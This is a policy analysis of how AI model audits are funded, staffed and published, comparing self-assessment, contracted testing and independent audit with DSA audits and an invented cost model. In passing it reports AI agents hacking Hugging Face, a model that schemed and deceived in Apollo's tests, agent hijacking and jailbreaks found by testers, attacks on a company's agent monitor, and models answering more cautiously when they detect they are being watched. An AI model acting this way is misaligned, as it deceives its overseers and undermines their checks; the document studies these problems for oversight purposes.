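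The court held that EU law at the time did not generally oblige a notified body to make surprise visits or test the products, although the body had to act on any signs of a problem. The EU has since required unannounced visits to makers of such implants. Even if someone else had paid the inspectors, they might not have exposed PIP, because they would still have given notice and relied on the company's paperwork. An AI auditor who saw only the logs the developer had selected could fail in the same way, whoever paid the fee.

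### The investigation at OpenAI

METR charged no fee for its summer 2026 investigation of the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI still had considerable influence over the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms on which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research answered seven agreed questions in six days. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The scope excluded related incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their task.

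OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The two sides negotiated wording to mark the cuts. METR stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers had to rely on METR to tell them whether the redactions mattered.

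OpenAI gave METR more access than originally planned. METR was due to spend two days on site, but after it pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited its researchers back twice and provided more complete records, including over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI also gave METR free credits to use its models, which METR estimated were worth about $400,000. METR's policy permits such credits, and the researchers used them for the investigation.

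METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. The researchers knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and they wrote that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. This is evidence that dependence on access can influence a report even when no fee is involved. An auditor with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

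Auditors who depend on a company's invitation can still publish criticism of it. In October 2026, METR reported that testers had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. It had published similar findings about Anthropic in March. However, companies may tolerate criticism that helps them fix a fault more readily than a conclusion that they should not release a model. None of this work gave METR the power to delay a release.

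### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as an employee. An evaluator could then follow a model through training and raise concerns before the company had planned a launch. But evaluators who share an office and daily problems with the developers risk adopting their outlook.

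On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Miles Brundage's institute, published an open letter with its conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter asked that evaluators have:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors
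- a direct route to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish their results
- protection against retaliation
- colleagues from other organisations, with different perspectives and specialities, in each company

Access to the board would matter most in a dispute over a release, because an evaluator could bypass the managers responsible for the launch. The Forum's members had an interest in the outcome because they could expect some of the resulting work, but most of their conditions would protect any evaluator. The letter did not settle who should pay.

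On the same day, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will attack new models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and test safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it said in its announcement that pooled or government money would be better and that neither yet existed.

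Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude-based services, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture has reason to want faults found because it is a customer, but it could lose revenue from the services it sells if its own evaluators reported that a new model was unfit for release. Illinois officials might have to decide whether a partnership like this breaches the state's ban on financial ties.

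METR began working inside Anthropic in October on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepted that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, and announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the authority to require METR to redact some sensitive findings. METR does not accept funding from frontier developers, so Anthropic has less financial influence over it than over Accenture, although METR still works there by invitation.

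Embedding could also concentrate the work in a few organisations. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who have deep access, with a larger group of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. A law could use both, with the embedded team gathering evidence throughout the year and a separate auditor who had never worked with the company reviewing it before each major release.

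### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could make public.

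The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures could protect trade secrets, but they could also weaken the audit. Employees may be reluctant to criticise a launch in front of a colleague who might report the conversation. A ban on working for two developers at once would make evaluators more dependent on a single company and leave fewer people able to compare how companies handle the same risk.

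Anthropic and OpenAI changed their position during the talks. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that both wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications. It said it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

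Anthropic's explanation for treating new firms differently is reasonable, since an inexperienced evaluator might misread a test or unknowingly publish something dangerous. But many of the auditors companies hire under the Accord and the Illinois law will be new to frontier AI. If developers must approve their reports, the public will get less independent information from these auditors than from those with longer records.

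A right to redact facts is narrower than a right to approve a report. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each decide which pieces of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. A company with that power can remove the evidence for calling a risk high, even though it cannot make the evaluator call the risk low. Readers are then left with an unsupported opinion that the company can dismiss.

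Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. Anthropic points out that details of its safety work could help malicious users, and that information about training and computing power is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

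The same fact is often both a trade secret and evidence of risk. The amount of computing power a developer used for a training run might help a rival copy its methods, and might also show that the new model is a larger advance than the developer has admitted. Someone other than the developer could decide whether to publish such facts, for example a regulator's technical staff who had seen the full report. The law could also set a deadline for objections, after which the auditor would be free to publish everything not in dispute.

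### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside auditors also depend on employees who will speak openly to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

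The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Without knowing what information they shared and which rules applied, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable policy or punished useful contact with an evaluator.

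Either way, other employees may now be more cautious with outside evaluators. An audit law could reduce the uncertainty by protecting employees who share information with the auditor and requiring the auditor to keep trade secrets. Employees could then answer questions and hand over relevant documents without first asking a manager. The company could still discipline someone who gave the same documents to a competitor or published them.

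### Ties to companies and to a movement

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

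Critics have also objected to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many people in the movement consider advanced AI a grave danger. The two kinds of ties could bias evaluators in opposite directions. An evaluator with friends at a company might go easy on it, while one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might read too much into a worrying test. People who share a background may also all overlook the same thing, though neither tie proves that a particular finding is wrong.

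AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models. Excluding everyone with a past employer, spouse or friend in the industry would remove much of the available expertise. Recruiting more broadly would help more than excluding these people. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor whose head of AI complains that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often models write insecure software. Contractors have their own conflicts of interest if they also sell services to developers.

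Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. A rival would have the skills and little reason to be lenient, but it could gain from delaying a competitor or learning its methods. The developer under review would therefore have good grounds to refuse the access a thorough audit needs.

### What different remedies would fix

Most of the proposed remedies address only part of the problem.

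| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer cannot shop for a lenient auditor | The developer may still limit access or publication |
| A levy on developers, paid into a common fund | The auditor's fee does not depend on pleasing the client | Someone must run the fund and judge the auditors' work |
| Payment by an insurer | The payer may lose money if the auditor misses a fault | Harms that the policy excludes or that exceed its limit |
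| Payment by government | The developer has no financial hold over the auditor | Budget cuts and political pressure |
| Rotation | No client is worth protecting indefinitely | The next client may also prefer a lenient auditor |
| Cooling-off periods | An auditor cannot move straight to a job with the client | Friendships, shared beliefs and a smaller pool of experts |
| Disclosure of ties, scope and cuts | Readers know when to be sceptical | The conflict itself |
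| Regulator access to the full report | A redaction cannot hide a fault from the state | A regulator without the staff or power to act |

Random assignment and a common fund work best together. If the developer still chose its auditor, it could look for a lenient one even though the fund paid. If it negotiated the fee with a randomly assigned auditor, it could insist on a price too low for a proper examination. The Gujarat researchers avoided this by fixing the fee high enough to cover the average cost of the work.

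Random assignment would be harder with few auditors. If a regulator had licensed five organisations, but two had commercial ties to the developer and a third was busy, the regulator could draw only from the remaining two, and the developer could prepare for both. Splitting an audit by speciality would help, because more organisations can test cybersecurity alone than can assess a whole company. The regulator could draw a different team for each part and appoint a lead auditor to combine the results.

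A levy could raise substantial sums, since developers can evidently afford much more than donors have provided. Anthropic's planned investment in the Accenture arrangement averages at least $200 million a year, while METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months to pay for all its work. A fund could spend some of the developers' money on auditors they would not have chosen. The levy would have to be compulsory, because a developer that could withdraw its contribution after a bad report would regain influence over the auditors.

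An insurer would have a more direct interest in an accurate audit than a fund. If it had agreed to pay for damage from a cyberattack, it would want to know before the launch how easily the model could help with one, and it could refuse cover until the developer fixed the problem. But the insurer would care about the claims it had to pay, which may differ from the harm done. It could exclude the most extreme risks from the policy and then have no financial reason to investigate them. Even without exclusions, an insurer whose liability stopped at $1 billion would lose no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. Refusing cover would delay a release only if the law required the developer to have insurance.

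Compulsory rotation of auditors has a discouraging record. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with a factory, but false reporting remained widespread, because an auditor who had to leave one factory still needed a good reputation with the others. After Enron, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress only required the lead audit partner to change every five years. That rule may suit AI better than rotating firms, because the audit organisation would keep its knowledge of a developer while new people reviewed the old judgements. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and a replacement would need time to learn as much about the company.

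Cooling-off periods should depend on the person's role. A one-year ban on auditors joining a company whose release they have just approved would prevent the temptation to approve it in the hope of a job. But a similar ban on every engineer who moves from a developer to an evaluator would deprive auditors of people who know where problems might be hidden. Those engineers could instead spend the year auditing companies other than their former employer.

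When a developer controls the public version of an audit report, giving the regulator the full text does the most to limit the damage. A UK committee has asked for METR's unredacted report on Anthropic, but a request is weaker than a legal right to receive it. If the auditor had to send its complete findings to the regulator and the developer at the same time, the developer could keep trade secrets from the public but could not hide a dangerous result from the regulator. For the findings to hold back a release, the law would also have to make the developer wait while the regulator read the report.

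## Self-assessment, contracted assessment and independent audit compared

Delaying a release costs a developer money, so an independent audit is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm that a cheaper assessment would not. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which all three kinds of assessor examined the same foundation model, so a comparison has to draw on scattered records of AI testing and on audits in other industries, especially the yearly audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

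In the table, a contracted assessment is one whose scope and fee the developer negotiates. In an independent audit, the law sets the scope and the auditor does not depend on the developer's goodwill. "Data" means at least one measurement, record or documented case, and "argument" means reasoning or an estimate.

| | Self-assessment | Contracted assessment | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest, because the staff and tools are already there (argument) | Hundreds of thousands of dollars for AI audits in general (argument) | Over $1 million for a leading model, plus the cost of delay (argument) |
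| Time before release | None beyond the developer's own testing (argument) | About a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 (data) | A few weeks to a few months for a basic audit (argument) |
| Expertise | Knows the model best but may lack specialists (argument) | Specialists in biology, hacking and deception tested GPT-5 (data) | Too few qualified people for a strict regime (argument) |
| Faults found | No public count | Several serious flaws that developers had missed (data) | 80% fewer false passes in the Gujarat factory trial (data from another industry) |
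| False alarms | Few, because the developer pays for the delay (argument) | One estimate of a model's ability was about twice too high (data) | More, because the auditor takes the blame for a miss but does not pay for a delay (argument) |
| Use by others | Little, because readers have reason to doubt it (argument) | Most serious findings by outsiders drew no specific public response (data) | A regulator could act on it, if the law allowed (argument) |

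### Fees and waiting times

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the rules for a high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. These estimates covered narrow products such as software that screens job applicants. Stein and colleagues' assumptions imply a team of 48 for a foundation model audit. At $300,000 a year per person, four weeks of work would cost about $1.1 million in staff time. Computing would add to this; METR used credits worth about $400,000 in its short investigation at OpenAI.

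The delay caused by an audit can cost a developer far more than the audit fee. For a model that would earn $1 billion in its first year, a six-week delay would cost about $115 million if the developer lost those sales for good, and less if customers bought later. A regulator would therefore reduce the cost of audits more by speeding them up than by capping fees.

A shortage of assessors can cause long delays, as it did for medical devices in the EU. The EU tightened its rules in 2021 and required new certificates for many devices already on sale. Commission surveys of notified bodies, the organizations that assess these devices, found that certification most often took 13 to 18 months. In 2023 the EU had to extend its deadlines, in some cases to 2028. A foundation model delayed by 13 months would probably be outdated by the time it was released. Notified bodies must publish their standard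 fees, but the total depends on how many hours they spend on a file.

Outside testers of AI models have usually had too little time. Broader assessments of a company's risks take longer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two in 2026, one from February to March and one from August to October, neither of which had to finish before a particular release.

### The shortage of auditors

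No authority licenses auditors of frontier models, so there is no official count of them. System cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results, give some indication. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. There were few outside evaluators, the same ones recurred across developers, and some had funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

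In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the assessors chosen but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. METR also works at Anthropic, so two of the largest developers already depend partly on the same small organisation. The December deadline under the White House Accord will increase demand for outside assessors.

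A stricter law would need many more people. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts proposal that would give verification organisations advance access to models and the power to question developers. Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a regime, and that training them may take longer than many supporters realise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, sets an even higher standard. He says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work.

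Contracted assessment makes better use of scarce specialists, because a developer can hire each one for a narrow task. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5's deception, hacking, laboratory planning and performance on long autonomous tasks, and gave some testers early versions with fewer safeguards. An independent audit could use the same specialists, but someone would have to combine their results into a judgement about the whole model.

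### What outside testers found, and what developers changed

Government testers have found flaws that developers missed. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought harmless. CAISI combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. About half of its attempts succeeded, allowing it to control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Because CAISI carried out the attacks after the launch, an audit that ended on release day could have missed the flaws.

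OpenAI also credited UK AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some led to engineering fixes, others to retrained filters or stricter enforcement. The same month, Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version of the model, even for use inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour to the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions, trained it further and released a later version. Anthropic acted on the warning but was not obliged to, and it decided for itself when the problem was fixed.

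Companies have more reason to publicise the flaws they fixed than those they left alone, so these cases may give too favourable a picture. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these faults without announcing it, so the true response rate is probably higher. Governments were not much more active, with documented policy responses to 40 of 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

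Researchers have less evidence on false alarms. One known case is METR's overestimate of GPT-5.4's abilities. Developers can help catch such errors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside evaluators sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings so it could try to reproduce them. UK AISI also varied key features of its test environments to see which mattered. These checks can expose a result that depends on a quirk of the test, although early notice also gives a developer time to prepare a rebuttal to an unwelcome finding.

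### Reporting flaws after release

Pre-release testers cannot match the variety of the millions of people who will later use a model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI needs the kind of reporting system that software security has had for decades. Someone who finds a security hole in a web browser can usually report it to the company, wait for a fix and then publish the details. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a language model may not know whom to tell, and may fear a lawsuit or the loss of their account.

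Longpre and colleagues propose a standard flaw report that would let a company reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and offer safe harbours to researchers who follow the rules. A coordinating body would pass reports on to other affected companies, because a jailbreak that works on one developer's model often works on another's.

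A system for users to report flaws costs little and does not delay a release. It does little for models with published weights, and most users would have no access to a model's internals. However, their reports could show what earlier assessments missed. A regulator could compare the number of serious flaws reported in audited and unaudited models to begin measuring whether audits work.

### The Digital Services Act audits

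The DSA requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The law sets the audit's scope, while the company chooses and pays the auditor, much as in Illinois. Before the law passed, EU officials forecast that each audit would cost between €55,000 and €545,000 a year.

The auditors have reported many failures. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion in 2025. One failed obligation is normally enough for a negative overall opinion. Only 6% of opinions on individual obligations were negative in the second year, down from 11% in the first. Auditors were best at catching specific lapses. In 43% of the reports, they gave a negative opinion on the platform's duty to tell people promptly what it had decided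 about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. KPMG is a DSA auditor and has an interest in showing that the system works.

Auditors did less well with open-ended duties. The DSA tells platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to public health and civic debate, but sets no limits. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the first 19 reports, 17 of them by EY, Deloitte or KPMG, and found that auditors mostly checked whether the platform had the right documents and procedures. The DSA also requires a risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks, which resembles a check before release. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this assessment, but they did not say whether a particular feature should have had one.

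Other reviews found similar weaknesses. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that some compliance benchmarks came from the platforms. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency reporting.

A company can replace a critical auditor, as X, formerly Twitter, did after the first round. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on the risk duties. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, saying that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. Its next auditor, BDO, belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold opinions on matters under investigation, and BDO withheld them. In KPMG's count, X had no negative opinions on individual obligations in 2025. Albert notes that the law allows companies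 to change auditors and that other EU rules require it from time to time, but the change removed the most critical opinions from that year's public record.

FTI also audits Pornhub, and in 2026 it found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that Pornhub again refused to verify ages across the site, arguing that this would push users to less safe sites and endanger their privacy. FTI rejected the argument but could not make Pornhub change anything, because only the Commission can enforce the law, and it has been slow to do so on systemic risk.

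Auditors of a foundation model would have to assess both kinds of duty. They could check whether the developer had run the tests it promised as reliably as DSA auditors check whether a platform sends its notices. They would also have to judge whether the remaining risk of a cyberattack is acceptable, which is closer to the question that most DSA auditors avoided.

### An expected-cost example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Let *q* be the chance that a model has a serious fault, *L* the loss if the fault reaches the public, and *d* the detection rate, the chance that the assessment catches the fault in time. Let *C* be the fee and *D* the cost of delay. The total expected cost is then:

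*qL*(1 − *d*) + *C* + *D*

Suppose *q* is 2%, and that self-assessment catches half of serious faults and costs $1 million in fees and delay, contracted assessment catches 60% and costs $23 million, and independent audit catches 70% and costs $90 million. The table gives total expected costs in millions of dollars.

| Loss if the fault gets through | Self-assessment (*d* = 0.5) | Contracted assessment (*d* = 0.6) | Independent audit (*d* = 0.7) |
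|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | **51** | 63 | 120 |
| $20 billion | 201 | **183** | 210 |
| $50 billion | 501 | 423 | **390** |

Self-assessment is cheapest for losses below $11 billion, contracted assessment between $11 billion and $33.5 billion, and independent audit above that.

The developer's costs may differ from the public's. If the developer expects to pay only a tenth of a $50 billion loss, its share is $5 billion, and self-assessment is its cheapest option even though an independent audit is cheapest for society. Requiring independent audits by law could correct this, as could making the developer liable for more of the damage.

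Nobody has measured the detection rates, and the result depends heavily on them. If an independent audit caught 60% of faults instead of 70%, it would never be worthwhile, because contracted assessment would catch as many for about a quarter of the cost. If it caught 65%, it would be worthwhile only for losses above $67 billion. The threshold would be the same if the auditor found 70% of faults but the developer ignored half of those that contracted assessment would have missed, so the power to make a developer act on findings can matter as much as the auditor's skill.

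False alarms would also raise the cost. If an independent audit wrongly held back one sound model in 20, and each false alarm cost $200 million, the expected cost would rise by about $10 million and the upper threshold would rise from $33.5 billion to about $38 billion.

A regulator could start to estimate detection rates by having two teams test the same model separately. Suppose the developer's team finds 20 serious flaws and an outside team finds 15, with 10 appearing on both lists. The developer's team found 10 of the outside team's 15 flaws, which suggests a detection rate of about 67%. The outside team found 10 of the developer's 20, which suggests a rate of 50%. The estimated total is therefore 30 flaws, five of which both teams missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes the two searches are independent, so if both teams look for the same easy flaws,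 it will overestimate their detection rates.

### Objections and replies

Delaying a release harms users as well as developers, because it postpones any benefits from the model. Auditors can shorten the delay by starting during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that starting early would also improve the tests, because the problem behind the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development and a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator and would gain work from the change, but its argument also counts against any law that requires only a final check before release.

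Audits may also favour large firms. A $1.5 million audit adds 1.5% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, and 15% to one that took $10 million. Lawmakers can exempt small firms or charge according to size. The Commission already charges platforms by size for its supervision under the DSA. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had charged the largest platforms €58.2 million to cover enforcement in 2025, with no platform paying more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit. Under the same formula, an AI developer that made a loss would pay nothing, so a levy on developers would have to be based on revenue or spending.

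Opponents' cost figures can include much more than audits. *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies*, from the technology trade association CCIA, puts the cost of complying with the DSA at about $750 million a year for US firms. That figure covers the whole Act, including content moderation and advertising rules, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of an audit.

Every additional auditor is another person who could leak secrets. If an audit had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion theft of weights, that risk would add $10 million to the audit's expected cost. Auditors have secrets too, such as their tests, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats confidentiality as something both sides need.

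The DSA reports support the fear of box-ticking. Developers' safety frameworks, which the Illinois auditors will have to check, are also a weak basis for an audit. When researchers scored 12 of them against risk management practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, the best scored 34% and the median was 18%. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, list box-ticking among the most urgent problems. They want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only validating those the company has selected. FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor can go further than its competitors under the same law, but may lose the client.

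The objection that audits give false reassurance is harder to answer, because a more impressive certificate would reassure people more. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that current testing lets a company proceed until someone else shows that its model is dangerous, and quotes UK AISI's statement that its tests are not comprehensive assessments of safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing alignment benchmarks.

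Models may also behave differently for auditors. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce reported that some models gave more cautious answers when they identified the user as AI company staff. The effect was small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had identified the user this way, which would make the effect harder for testers to notice. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also describes the difficulty of predicting how a model that detects it is being observed would act elsewhere.

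Supporters can reply that an honest report states what the auditor tested and does not call the model safe, but customers may read only the headline. In the example above, if a certificate raised the possible loss by half because people used the model in riskier settings, an independent audit would cost more than contracted assessment at every level of loss. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A law could reduce that danger by stating that passing an audit does not shield a developer from lawsuits.

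### Mixed designs

A regulator could let developers assess their own models and send independent auditors to a random fifth of releases. With the invented numbers above, fee and delay would average about $19 million per release, and the average detection rate would rise only from 50% to 54%. Random checks would not be the cheapest option at any level of loss. But if the threat of an audit made developers test more carefully, so that they caught 60% of faults themselves at no extra cost, the overall rate would reach 62%, and random checks would be cheapest for losses between about $7 billion and $45 billion. Penalties for careless testing would have to be large enough to make developers this careful. Random checks would also leave four in five releases without an independent audit, which is hard to accept if a single fault could be catastrophic.

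Independent audits could instead be limited to the most dangerous models. If developers released 20 models a year and only four needed a full audit, fees and delays would cost $376 million in total, compared with $1.8 billion for auditing all 20. As with any capability threshold, choosing the four would be difficult, and any dangerous model that passed the screening test would not get a full audit.

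Contracted assessment could become more independent if someone other than the developer arranged the contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that safety claims would no longer rest on tests run by the developer or by vendors it had selected. The specialists could keep running the same narrow tests, but they would have less reason to please the developer.

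Several evaluators could also examine the same model. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to let evaluators from different organisations share how their conclusions differ. If two teams each miss 40% of serious faults for unrelated reasons, together they miss 16%. If they use the same methods and miss the same faults, the second team adds almost nothing. A regulator would therefore do better to pair an AI safety group with a conventional security firm than with another AI safety group.

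The choice could also depend on how the developer plans to release the model. For a model offered only through an API, a regulator might accept self-assessment and a brief outside test at launch, followed by a full audit within a few months. The developer would have to undergo the full audit and fix what the auditor found before publishing the weights.
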